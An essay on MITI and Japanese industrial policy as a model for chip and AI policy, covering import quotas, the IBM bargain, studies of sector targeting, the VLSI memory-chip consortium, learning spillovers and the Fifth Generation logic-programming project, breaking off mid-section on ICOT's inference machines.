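# MITI and the Japanese Developmental State as a Model for AI and Chip Industrial Policy

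## Johnson's account of MITI, and whether steering money to chosen sectors worked

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran Japan's industrial policy from 1949 until 2001, when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) succeeded it. Industrial policy is government action to promote or protect particular domestic industries. Japan's economy grew by around 10 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, according to Okazaki's *Development state evolving* (2017). Economists and historians have argued ever since about how much of that growth was due to MITI.

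MITI owes most of its fame abroad to the political scientist Chalmers Johnson. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, Johnson (1982) argued that nobody could understand the speed and form of Japanese growth without considering the ministry's contribution. He called Japan a developmental state, meaning one that makes economic development its first aim and steers private firms towards it. People now cite the book in arguments over chips and AI, but it covers only 1925 to 1975. That period ends a year before MITI's memory-chip consortium (the VLSI project) began, seven years before the Fifth Generation project (MITI's programme for AI computers), and decades before METI's present subsidies.

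### Johnson's model

Johnson's central contrast is between market-rational and plan-rational states. The government of a market-rational state, with the United States as the standard case, sets the rules of competition and accepts the outcome, even if the country ends up without a steel industry. A plan-rational government, such as Japan's, decides which industries the country ought to have and looks for ways to get them. Private firms in Japan still own the factories and compete, unlike in a Soviet-type command economy, which Johnson thought wasteful and stifling.

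*Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) quotes Ōjimi Yoshihisa, a senior MITI official, explaining how the ministry chose industries. MITI picked steel, oil refining, petrochemicals, cars, aircraft, machinery and electronics, which, given costs at the time, "should be the most inappropriate for Japan". It picked them because demand for their products rises quickly with income, and because their technology and labour productivity improve fast. In economists' terms, MITI set aside Japan's existing comparative advantage (the goods it could already make relatively cheaply) in favour of industries where it might acquire one.

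Johnson's model has four elements. The first is a small, inexpensive, elite bureaucracy that chooses the industries, chooses the means and supervises competition. In the extracts from his book that Yang published with a commentary for American readers, Johnson wants mostly generalists trained in law and economics, who rotate often and retire by 55. The second is enough political freedom for these officials to act. Parliament and the courts serve as safety valves and hold off interest groups, so that "the politicians reign and the bureaucrats rule". The third is the use of market-conforming methods, which change what is profitable for firms but leave the decisions to them. The fourth is a pilot agency, a single ministry with enough powers to coordinate the rest. MITI covered planning, energy, production, trade and a share of finance.

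Johnson was more careful about this than many who cite him. *Japanese Miracle* (Tyabji, 1984) quotes him admitting that he "cannot prove" that any given industry would have failed to grow without the policy. He set out to show only that the government affected the rate of investment in strategic industries. He warned that Japan's achievements had come with drawbacks, and he doubted that the United States could free an agency like MITI from Congress, the courts and special interests. He considered the Department of Defense the nearest American equivalent.

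### The tools

MITI's strongest tool was its control over foreign currency. A law of December 1949 put all foreign exchange under government control, and every six months the government drew up a budget for spending it. MITI wrote the part that covered imported goods. Some goods got automatic approval within an overall limit. For the others, which took 70 to 80 per cent of the budget in the 1950s, MITI fixed a sum for each product and divided it among individual firms.

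That amounts to an import quota. If MITI allots *B* dollars to a product with a world price of *p*, the country can import at most *B/p* units. A hypothetical $10 million for lathes at $10,000 each would allow 1,000 lathes. Scarcity pushes the domestic price above *p*, and whoever holds an allocation keeps the difference. MITI was in effect handing out profits, and as Okazaki explains, it tied them to things it wanted from firms, such as exports or new equipment. It could also control an industry through its raw materials, as it did with cotton spinners. In 1954 the government cut the currency allotted to passenger-car imports, and those imports fell sharply and stayed low.

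Until Japan began to open to foreign capital in the late 1960s, foreign technology also needed MITI's approval to enter the country. Sellers usually offered it as a package with part-ownership, joint ventures and seats for their own managers. In Tyabji's summary of Johnson, MITI separated the technology from the rest of the package and pressed for lower royalties. The car industry shows why sellers accepted this. From 1952 MITI restricted foreign investment in car-making, so a European firm that wanted to earn anything from Japanese production had good reason to sell a licence. Austin sold one to Nissan, Hillman to Isuzu and Renault to Hino.

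The government also provided cheap credit. The Japan Development Bank, which it founded in 1951 and later funded from postal savings, lent more in the 1950s than all the private banks' long-term loans combined. Firms in designated industries could also write off half the cost of new equipment in its first year. They still owed the tax later, but with interest rates around 10 per cent, deferring 100 yen of tax for five years cut its present cost to about 62 yen. Private credit tended to go to the same industries. Large firms relied on bank loans, the banks depended on the Bank of Japan, and the Bank of Japan relied on MITI for estimates of what each industry would need.

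Administrative guidance depended on all of these. It meant informal requests with no specific statute behind them, and Johnson thought it perhaps the most important of the market-conforming methods, though "obviously open to abuse". A firm could refuse a request, but it would have to go back to the same officials for its next currency allocation or licence.

Tyabji, writing for Indian readers, pointed out that India had controls over investment, share issues, foreign exchange and trade comparable to Japan's, but its industry still performed poorly. This makes it hard to credit the controls alone for Japan's success.

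### The bargain with IBM

MITI used these tools together in the computer industry. In 1960 IBM held the patents that any computer maker needed, some 5,000 of them in Japan and abroad, and Japanese firms were far behind. But IBM's subsidiary, IBM Japan, could not send profits home unless MITI licensed it under the law on foreign capital.

Talks opened in April 1960, and MITI pressed IBM to license its basic patents to Japanese manufacturers. By Shimamoto's account, MITI eventually yielded to IBM's demands because long negotiations would also have delayed the Japanese manufacturers. MITI won substantial concessions in return. From December 1960, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba and several others held licenses to the patents on identical terms. IBM refused to accept a cap on the number of machines it could build in Japan but agreed to delay production by two years, which pushed its popular 1401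 model back to 1963.

MITI used the two years to obstruct imports of the 1401, while Japanese firms arranged to bring in technology from IBM's American competitors. Public bodies gave priority to domestic machines. In August 1963, for example, the national universities had twenty Japanese computers and one foreign one. In 1961 foreign machines made up 78.9 per cent of the value of computers delivered in Japan. Domestic machines led the market from 1968, although IBM Japan was still the largest single supplier in 1970.

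The bargain worked because MITI held something IBM wanted and could not get elsewhere, and because the technology already existed and was for sale. Even with the patents, the Japanese machines needed years of protection, purchasing and subsidy before they could compete.

### How the tools weakened

By 1959 Japan no longer seemed to need to ration dollars, and the International Monetary Fund and Japan's trading partners said so. In June 1960 the cabinet promised to free 80 per cent of imports from currency allocation within three years, up from 41 per cent. The share reached almost 90 per cent by the end of 1962. In April 1964 the government abolished the foreign-exchange budget and kept open import quotas for the remaining imports.

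MITI was slow to lift import controls in the industries it cared about most. It kept the quota on passenger cars until October 1965, by which time Japan was already exporting them. It also tried to replace the powers it was losing. A 1963 bill would have let it intervene in mergers and cooperation among firms in cars, tyres, special steel, petrochemicals and ferroalloys. The Ministry of Finance, the financial world and the Socialist opposition did not support the bill, and parliament rejected it. MITI still had loans, tax relief and its powers over foreign capital, but it now had fewer powers to back up its guidance. Johnson's account of a formidable MITI mostly describes the 1950s and early 1960s.

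### Did the money go to the right places?

By Okazaki's figures, output per worker in the private economy rose by 0.713 million yen at 1955 prices from 1955 to 1975. Movement of workers towards sectors with higher or faster-rising productivity explains 0.205 million of that, or 29 per cent. But this includes the many workers who left farming. Within mining and manufacturing, movement between industries explains only about 9 per cent of the gain. So if MITI's targeting mattered a great deal, it was probably by making the chosen industries more productive, for instance through newer equipment.

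Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, which a journal published in final form in 1996, looked for exactly that effect. They used thirteen broad industries and measured the help each one got through development-bank loans, tax relief, subsidies and trade protection. Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, sets out the reasoning. If every sector gets cheap loans, no sector is a favourite, and capital has no reason to move. So what counts is each sector's treatment in a given year minus the economy-wide average for that year:

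*x(i,t) = P(i,t) − average P(t)*

Here *P* is the amount of one kind of help that sector *i* receives in year *t*. The regression then asks whether sectors with better treatment went on to have faster productivity growth *g*:

*g(i,t) = a + b·x(i,t−1) + c·x(i,t−5) + error*

Each tool has two coefficients, *b* for help given one year earlier and *c* for help given five years earlier. Productivity growth means growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain. If targeting worked, the coefficients should be positive.

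Beason and Weinstein found no evidence that Japan's industrial policy measures raised productivity. Labour and capital did flow to favoured sectors, so the policy had some effect, but if anything, productivity grew more slowly in the sectors that got more support. A disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors where larger scale did not lower unit costs.

Pinkovskiy, then an undergraduate at Columbia, repeated the exercise for the 1990s with loans, taxes and subsidies, and also found no estimated effect that differed reliably from zero. Tax relief appeared to help when mining was left out, but Pinkovskiy suspected this was an artefact of the tax records. They lump all machinery together, so relief attributed to electrical machinery and cars may have gone to struggling makers of general machinery.

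A well-known weakness of the negative result is that governments often help industries because they are in trouble. Suppose a declining sector would have shrunk by 4 per cent a year and aid slows that to 2 per cent, while an unaided sector grows by 5. The aid worked, but the correlation between aid and growth is still negative. Oil undercut coal from 1958, for example, but MITI held to a coal production target of 55 million tons until 1966, and development-bank loans to the mines rose in the 1960s. Comparing growth with aid from five years earlier does little to solve this, because a sector in long decline is declining at both dates.

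Half of the finding survives the objection, though. Records show that the money went disproportionately to lagging industries, whatever effect it had there. *Industrial Policy, Innovation Policy, and Japanese Competitiveness* reports the same pattern in the wider literature, with most resources going to large "backward" industries that had political influence. MITI did not choose all of these allocations, but they are hard to reconcile with a bureaucracy that politicians left free to pursue development.

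A second problem, perhaps the bigger one for anyone interested in chips, is that the sectors are too broad. Kiyota and Okazaki (2016), in *Assessing the Effects of Japanese Industrial Policy Change during the 1960s*, object that MITI targeted products, which data on thirteen industries are too coarse to show. "Electrical machinery" groups semiconductors and computers with motors and washing machines, so the sector average could hide the effect of a policy that transformed memory chips. The IBM bargain would hardly show up in figures for loans, taxes, subsidies or tariffs.

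### Two sharper tests

Kiyota and Okazaki went down to 227 manufacturing industries and followed them from 1960 to 1969, while the currency quotas were coming off. The timing differed by product: 163 of the industries lost their quotas in 1961 and 1962, another 31 between 1963 and 1969, and 25 kept them throughout. Put simply, their equation is

*ln Z = industry effect + year effect + industry trend + γ·ln(1+τ) + λ·d + η·d·ln(1+τ) + error*

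*Z* is output, employment or another measure of performance, *τ* is the tariff, and *d* changes from 0 to 1 when the quota is removed. The year effect controls for the national boom, and the industry trend controls for steady growth or decline that would have happened anyway. Including the industry trend partly answers the objection about troubled sectors.

Removing quotas seemed to raise labour productivity, as Japanese economic historians had generally believed, but the gain disappeared once those controls were included. Output and employment fell when a quota was removed, and tariffs cushioned the fall, but neither quotas nor tariffs had a detectable effect on output per worker. Protection seems to have kept industries bigger without making them more efficient. *Effects of Industrial Policy on Productivity* (Kiyota and Okazaki, 2013), which used 100 industries, had earlier found a limited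 positive effect that took time to appear, so I would treat the absence of a detectable effect here with some caution.

The study also measures only what happened when protection ended in the 1960s, after many industries had grown up behind it. It cannot show what would have happened to the car industry if MITI had let imports in freely in 1954, which is the kind of question people most want answered.

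South Korea offers better evidence on that kind of question. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) studies the Korean government's drive from 1973 to 1979 to push cheap credit into steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The programme had clear start and end dates, and its timing came from military fears after President Nixon said that American allies in Asia would have to defend themselves. Lane could therefore check the earlier trends in targeted and untargeted industries, then subtract the change in the untargeted industries after 1973 from the change in the targeted ones.

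Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100 per cent relative to the others, and their labour productivity was more than 15 per cent higher by the end. Industries that bought from them also gained. The export advantage took years to appear and outlasted the programme, so studies that look only a few years ahead may miss such effects. Lane classes Beason and Weinstein's work among the early correlational studies.

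Korean planners treated Japan as a blueprint and borrowed parts of a 1958 Japanese plan, so the Korean result is relevant to MITI. It shows that a package of this type can build industries in a country that is catching up, but not that Japan's own package did so. Korea's planners also had the advantage of choosing industries that Japan had already shown to be achievable. Faster growth in the favoured industries does not settle whether the gains were worth the cost.

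### What firms did with MITI's plans

Statistical studies treat policy as something MITI did to industries. Business historians have paid more attention to how firms responded, and firms did not reliably do what MITI wanted. MITI believed in scale, and Shimamoto shows that it usually proposed a single national company for a new industry. If that failed, it backed a few large firms and kept the others out.

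MITI failed to prevent overbuilding in petrochemicals. It started with four favoured producers in the 1950s and had approved five more by 1964. To slow the rush, it kept raising the minimum size for a new ethylene plant, from 40,000 tons in 1960 to 300,000 in 1967. The established firms expected this to deter newcomers, but newcomers raised the money and built at the new size, and the established firms built second plants. Tonen got approval for a plant with a small front end and an oversized back end, then asked MITI for permission to correct the imbalance. Overoptimistic demand forecasts, which MITI and the industry shared, also encouraged companies to build. When demand fell in the 1970s, Japan had far too many ethylene plants, and companies had to form cartels to scrap them.

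MITI got the single company it wanted in aircraft, and the result was worse. Six manufacturers were paid their costs plus a profit margin to build parts for the YS-11 airliner, so they had no reason to save money and little reason to care whether airlines wanted the plane. The national company lost 14.5 billion yen in the 1970 financial year alone. The car industry became a major exporter without the controls MITI wanted. MITI had planned to sort the carmakers into three groups and restrict new entry, but the 1963 bill that would have given it the power to do so failed.

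Computers were the most successful of Shimamoto's three cases, and that success also followed a defeat for the ministry. In 1960 MITI proposed merging the makers into one state-sponsored company, but the makers refused and the Ministry of Finance was reluctant to pay. MITI then dealt with financing and research separately. IBM rented out its computers, and Japanese firms could not afford to wait years for rental income, so a jointly owned rental company bought their machines and leased them to users. The makers had to buy back old machines when leases ended, so a bad computer was still expensive for its maker, and production stayed competitive. For research, Fujitsu, Oki and NEC shared up to 350 million yen in subsidies to develop a large computer called FONTAC. It never went on sale, but the three firms learned what the others could do and used what they had learned in competing products.

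## Joint research to catch up in memory chips: the VLSI project and after

By the mid-1970s, MITI could no longer shield Japanese electronics firms from foreign competition as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1974, under US pressure, the government fully opened the Japanese market to imported chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's chronology. The same year, news came of IBM's Future System, a planned line of large computers with far denser memory chips than any Japanese firm could make. Okuyama Kōsuke, president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, likens the shock to the arrival of the American "black ships" in the 1850s.

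The chips were dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. Each generation of DRAM held four times as many bits as the one before. Japanese firms had finished their 4-kilobit chips and were about to start on 16 kilobits. At three years per generation, they would need twelve years to get through 16, 64 and 256 kilobits to one megabit, which by Okuyama's reckoning meant 1988. IBM seemed to be moving twice as fast.

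### How the project worked

MITI responded with a research consortium, in which rival firms used government money to do joint research from 1976 to 1980. It was named after very large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with more than about 100,000 elements. The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, along with two companies that groups of these firms jointly owned. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) explains that MITI wanted to protect Japan's makers of large computers, which were these five firms, although Toshiba had already stopped building them. MITI left out Sharp and Matsushita, which made consumer electronics.

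About 100 researchers from the five firms and MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory worked full time in a joint laboratory, on premises leased from NEC. The organisers gave it a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would not benefit from having it next door. Its director, Tarui Yasuo, came from the government laboratory. In the museum's account, *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Tarui attributes the project's success partly to its choice of subjects. The laboratory worked on basic problems that all five firms shared, mainly how to draw finer patterns on silicon and how to grow better silicon crystals. It avoided design work close to actual products, so the firms could pool their research and still compete with different chips.

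The planners made a large mistake in expecting that chipmakers in the 1980s would have to draw circuits with electron beams because light would be too coarse. Engineers kept improving the optical method, and it remained good enough. Sigurdson gives this and American complaints about unfair subsidy as the two reasons why the planned second stage of the project never happened. Sigurdson also credits the project's success to MITI officials who could foresee the next ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the mistaken forecast about electron beams.

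A 2018 METI white paper puts the project's total cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, or 40 per cent. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) also gives a public share of 40 per cent, and reports that the consortium continued until 1986 on company money alone. But Sigurdson reports that the government and the firms paid 30 billion yen each, and the museum's chronology gives a total of 110 billion.

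Whatever the exact figure, the money was significant for chip research. Sigurdson estimates that the project's early funding was worth 3 to 4 per cent of Japanese companies' chip sales. METI calculates that subsidies to the five firms and the consortium from 1973 to 1984 came to at most 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of sales, compared with 1.3 to 4.1 per cent for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. METI's comparison understates Japan's support because the five firms were general electrical manufacturers, and the sales in its calculation include everything else they made.

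The state telephone company, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), also sponsored chip research, and had started its own VLSI project in 1975. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that NTT gave Japanese firms designs and production technology for 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit DRAMs at little cost. They quote the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, who thought that Japanese makers could not have caught up so quickly without NTT's help. What NTT provided was closer to a finished product than anything from MITI's joint laboratory, so NTT may deserve some of the credit that MITI usually gets.

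### Japan's rise in DRAM

Japanese firms trailed the Americans in the 4-kilobit and 16-kilobit generations. They took the largest share of the world market at 64 kilobits, according to the museum's history, *Manufacturers in Japan enter the DRAM market and integration densities are improved*. At one time in the 1980s they supplied about 90 per cent of the world's 256-kilobit DRAMs. Their share of the market for all chips rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988, according to METI. Sigurdson puts it at 53 per cent in 1989, when American firms had 37 per cent.

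METI attributes this rise to the project, and reports that products using its results had sales of over 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. That is thirty times the cost of the research, but it does not measure the return on that spending, because it counts sales rather than profits and includes chips that the firms would have made and sold anyway.

The strongest argument for the project concerns production equipment. Before 1976 Japanese chipmakers depended on American suppliers for their machines. The American company GCA had around 90 per cent of the world market for wafer steppers, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. Nikon brought out a stepper in 1980 and Canon followed in 1983, and GCA's dominance ended. The project had put most of its effort into this part of chipmaking. But Nikon and Canon took part only as paid suppliers and had no right to the research results.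 Sigurdson cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the budget went on buying advanced equipment from the United States.

Some company insiders told Sigurdson that only the equipment makers benefited. They said the researchers in the joint laboratory had little support from their companies' business departments, and that the firms joined because it made no sense to refuse free money. They also complained that the project concentrated on DRAM production and neglected microprocessors, other logic chips and software. These are recollections by interested parties, but their last complaint seems more credible in hindsight because American firms later recovered in those areas.

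Other factors also helped Japan catch up in memory chips. Japanese firms already had expertise in memory: NEC had developed a 1-kilobit DRAM in 1971, and in 1974, two years before the project, Itō Kiyoo of Hitachi invented a cell layout that reduced electrical noise. The firms' strict quality control gave them a high yield (the proportion of chips that work), and computer makers in both Japan and the United States valued their DRAMs for reliability. They could keep building factories through bad years by drawing on income from their other businesses. They also had customers at home, because large computers were the main use for DRAM in the 1970s, the five firms built such computers themselves, and public bodies had long favoured domestic machines.

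How Japan's memory industry would have developed without the VLSI project is unknown, and there was only one such project to study, so estimating its effect requires judgement. Japanese firms were already catching up, and the project probably sped this up, most plausibly by improving the equipment and processes that all five firms needed. The evidence does not support the claim that the project created the Japanese memory industry.

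### Learning, and who gains from it

People who favour state support for chips often appeal to learning by doing, the fall in a producer's unit cost as its cumulative output grows. The usual formula is

*cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)*

where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast the firm learns. Suppose each doubling of output cuts cost by 20 per cent. Then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, which makes *b* about 0.32. A chip that costs $10 today will cost $8 after one doubling, $6.40 after two and $5.12 after three, or 51 per cent of the original cost.

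In chipmaking, learning consists largely of raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow note that up to 90 per cent of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that with experience the failure rate can fall below 10 per cent. If a wafer holding 100 chips costs $1,000 to process, each working chip costs $100 when ten work and about $11 when ninety do.

A steep learning curve does not by itself justify a subsidy. If one more chip costs $10 to make today and sells for $8, but the experience of making it will save the firm $3 later, the firm will make the chip without help because it gains $1 overall. Firms do price this way. But if the experience saves the firm only $1, and the other $2 of savings goes to rivals who pick up the knowledge for free, which economists call a spillover, the firm would lose $1 and will not make the chip, even though the industry as a whole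 would gain $1. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 would make the chip worth making for the firm.

The rivals' location also matters, because the country gains if they are domestic but spends more on the chip than it gets back if they are foreign. So learning alone justifies the spending, in terms of the country's own interest, only if the spillovers stay mostly at home. The government may still want chip factories for security, or to avoid depending on one or two suppliers.

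Irwin and Klenow measured DRAM spillovers directly, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 and seven generations of chip. They defined a firm's experience as

*E = own output + α × output of other domestic firms + γ × output of foreign firms*

with all outputs cumulative. If α and γ are both zero, a firm learns only from its own production. If both are one, it learns as much from anyone else's. They estimated that costs fell by an average of 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. The average values of α and γ were 0.28 and 0.32, so a rival's chip added about a third as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, and foreign rivals counted for as much as domestic ones. Since the rest of the world usually made over three times as many chips as any single firm, spillovers added up to more than the firm's own experience.

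Irwin and Klenow's results count against two popular explanations of Japan's success. They found no difference in how fast Japanese and foreign firms learned, contrary to the claim that Japanese firms learned faster. They also found little sign that Japanese output helped other Japanese firms more than it helped foreign ones, as it should have if Japan had absorbed American knowledge while keeping its own at home, including the results of the VLSI project. Finally, they found that little learning carried over from one DRAM generation to the next, which weakens the idea that a government could buy lasting leadership by subsidising a single generation.

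Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices, market shares and an assumed sensitivity of demand to price. They also could not distinguish free spillovers from knowledge that firms had traded, for example in joint ventures, and traded knowledge needs no subsidy. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another kind of memory chip, the EPROM, and also found that firms learned mainly from their own production and that the nationality of rivals made little difference. But Gruber found some sign that Japanese companies learned faster, and found that much of the learning carried over between chip generations, so neither question is settled.

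More recently, in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip design firms reported what they paid factories in different countries to make their chips. The data exclude memory chips. Assuming that factories learn only from their own output of the same technology, they estimated that each doubling of experience cut costs by 4.5 per cent. Allowing for learning from the factory's other technologies raised the estimate to 12.4 per cent, and allowing for learning from other countries raised it to 22.3 per cent.

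A factory gained about seven times as much experience from a unit it made itself as from a unit made abroad. But foreign output was often more than seven times as large, so knowledge from abroad probably mattered more in total. Latecomers such as China provide evidence for this, because they charged less than the pioneers from the day they entered, as if they had started partway down the learning curve. Subsidies for new factories could produce the same pattern, and Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They also treat each country as a single producer, so their estimates cannot show whether knowledge spreads more easily within a country than between countries. Irwin and Klenow's older study of DRAM is still the better source for that comparison.

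Both studies suggest that a country subsidising its chipmakers also helps their foreign competitors. Goldberg and colleagues add that this benefit is not automatic, because firms can withhold technology or cut off particular countries. They found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japanese firms, for example, had entered the business in the 1950s with technology licensed from abroad.

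### Evidence from later consortia

The VLSI project paid for shared research rather than for output. In principle, this deals with spillovers more neatly, because firms that expect to learn from each other anyway agree in advance to split the cost. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) tests whether such arrangements work, using data on nearly all the government-backed consortia that Japanese companies formed between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had usable records. The VLSI project was too early to be included.

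Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar firms that had not joined. Patenting rose in both groups, which suggests that MITI and other ministries tended to pick fields that were already promising. It rose more among members. In the strictest test, which controls for fixed differences between firms and between projects, members gained about 5 per cent, measured by their American patents.

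The gain shrank as consortia neared their end, then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were holding back ideas. Until 1990 the government usually assigned patents from joint research to the consortium, so a firm with a good idea had reason to wait and patent it later under its own name.

Some consortia did much better than others. To gauge how much members could learn from one another, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared their patent portfolios. If *F* lists a firm's patents by field, the similarity of firms *i* and *j* is

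*T = (F_i · F_j) / √[(F_i · F_i)(F_j · F_j)]*

which is 1 when the two firms patent in the same proportions across fields and 0 when they have no field in common. Consortia of technologically similar firms produced more patents. So did those that research managers described as doing more basic research, although this information covered far fewer projects. Competition between members in the same product markets seemed to hurt, but less reliably. The size of the budget made little difference, either because design matters more than money or because firms were running parallel projects of their own that the budgets did not show.

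By these standards the VLSI project was well designed in most respects. The members worked on similar technologies and chose basic, common problems. Their direct competition was a weakness, but keeping product design out of the laboratory would have reduced the conflict. Still, the average gain from later consortia was modest, and a patent does not ensure a profitable chip.

### The decline

Japan's success in DRAM led to a trade dispute with the United States. American negotiators treated the VLSI project as proof that the Japanese government was targeting their industry. In 1986 the two governments signed a semiconductor agreement in which Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan.

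The United States started its own consortium, Sematech, in 1987. Up to 1996, Sematech received over $850 million from its member companies and roughly the same from the Defense Department's research agency. It first tried to get chipmakers to develop production processes together, but they did not want to share methods that gave them an advantage. In its second year it turned to joint projects between chipmakers and their American equipment suppliers, a group the VLSI project had not worked with closely. American chipmakers had recovered by the mid-1990s, and federal funding ended in 1996. The recovery cannot be credited to Sematech alone, because Intel and others had abandoned DRAM, and American firms had moved into logic chips just as demand for personal computers took off.

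Japan lost the DRAM market to newer rivals. Large buyers began turning to suppliers in Korea and Taiwan, where governments had backed the industry from early on. Korea's three chip conglomerates, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, made 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and a state research institute worked alongside them. In Japan, the recession of the early 1990s squeezed the parent companies that had paid for new factories, and managers who had prospered from DRAM were slow to change course. The Japanese study *第二次半導体国家プロジェクトの発足* ("The launch of the second national semiconductor project") quotes NEC's president as saying that in 2001 DRAM prices fell to a twentieth of their earlier level in little more than a year. By then Hitachi and NEC had merged their DRAM businesses into one company, Elpida.

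MITI and the chipmakers returned to joint research, which had seemed to work before. According to the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003), the industry had gone a decade with almost no joint projects when a series of new consortia began in 1995. The two largest early ones started in 1996. Ten chipmakers funded Selete, which tested and developed equipment for larger, 300-millimetre silicon wafers. MITI funded ASET, which worked on longer-term technology and received $100 million in its first year.

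Selete's member firms had committed about $280 million over five years, but a slump and continued improvements to the older wafers delayed the changeover until around 2002. The firms were left paying for a clean room they did not yet need. Ham and colleagues point out that when an industry plans together, a wrong forecast hurts every firm involved.

ASET did what it had promised, and its first phase produced 1,288 technical disclosures and 246 patent applications. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, calls the research satisfactory but says that it won little appreciation and that neither ASET nor its successors turned the industry around. Fujimura attributes this to a change in the technical problem. In the 1970s, how small a circuit could be depended almost entirely on the lithography equipment, which engineers could improve without worrying much about the other manufacturing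 steps. By the 1990s the steps depended on each other. To make copper wiring, for instance, a factory has to polish copper and a fragile insulator at the same rate, although one is much harder than the other. The equipment supplier, the materials supplier and the chipmaker have to solve that problem together.

The new consortia made this difficult. Chipmakers ran Selete and gave the suppliers no part in managing it. Selete and a later government project, MIRAI, worked in the same building, but their researchers heard about each other's results only at public seminars and academic meetings, and they did much the same work on new insulating materials. Materials companies set up a third consortium of their own. The big chipmakers kept developing their most important processes privately, so the shared research often duplicated spending instead of saving it. By the time Fujimura wrote, Japanese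 companies' share of the world chip market had fallen to about 27 per cent, roughly where it had been in 1975. Japan's materials suppliers, whom the chipmakers had largely shut out, held about 70 per cent of the world market for their products.

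## The Fifth Generation project: a state bet on one approach to AI, 1982 to 1992

While the VLSI project was still under way, MITI began planning a kind of computer that nobody had built. By 1979 Japanese computers were roughly as good as foreign ones, which left less to copy. Furukawa Kōichi, one of the researchers, writes in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) that the planners wanted to move from catching up to contributing original technology to the world, and accepted the risks. National reputation mattered too. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who followed the work from the start, had expected it to refute the charge that Japan only exploited imported knowledge.

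The planning committees held more than a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. They considered five kinds of technology, including scientific supercomputers and high-performance workstations, and settled on computers that would draw inferences from stored knowledge. The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then VLSI chips, but they all carried out instructions one after another. The Fifth Generation would have many processors working at once. According to Ray (1993, *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*), MITI hoped that these machines would understand spoken instructions, reason as people do and explain their conclusions.

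### Computing with logic

The planners chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and leaves the computer to work out what follows. The best-known language of this type was Prolog, which came from Europe. Here are two facts, followed by a rule that takes up two lines:

```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).

grandparent(X, Z) :-
    parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

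The rule means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. A user who wants to know Aiko's grandchildren types the query

```
?- grandparent(aiko, Z).
```

Prolog sets X to Aiko and looks for a child of hers. It finds Ben, looks for a child of Ben's, finds Chie, and returns Z = chie. If Ben had no children, Prolog would go back and try Aiko's next child. The programmer doesn't have to describe this search. The same rule can also find Chie's grandparents. Each step counts as one logical inference, and the project measured its computers in logical inferences per second.

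Parallel hardware seemed to suit this way of working. If Aiko had four children, four processors could search at the same time, each starting from a different child. An expert system, which applies a specialist's rules to a problem such as a medical diagnosis, might have thousands of rules and far more branches to explore. The planners also hoped to use logic at every level, from processor design to applications.

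Prolog was a poor language for parallel machines because it had no good way to describe processes that run at the same time and wait for each other's results. Ueda Kazunori designed a replacement, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1. When several rules could apply, a KL1 program committed to one and dropped the others. This made KL1 much easier to run on many processors, but it removed Prolog's automatic search, which Furukawa considered a serious loss. The researchers found ways to program the search themselves, but automatic search through many branches had been much of the reason for combining logic with parallel hardware.

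### The institute and its machines

MITI opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982, with Fuchi Kazuhiro as director. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp lent it researchers. According to Ray, ICOT had 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 in 1990, and 184 people worked there over ten years, all under 35.

MITI had expected the firms to match its funding, but they contributed only people, and the government paid for those as well. The government spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and 24 billion in the last four. The total of about 54 billion yen was nearly twice what METI says the government put into the VLSI project. A substantial part of the money went to the firms as research contracts.

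ICOT first built a Prolog workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), partly to give its own researchers a machine to work on. It ran at about 35,000 inferences per second, which beat the target, and ICOT had about 100 made. Its successor ran at 330,000 in a cabinet one-sixth the size. ICOT then designed five parallel inference machines. Furukawa expected the 256-processor model to peak at more than 100 million inferences per second, or about 390,000 per processor. Nearly all of the gain over the second PSI would therefore come from the number of processors.

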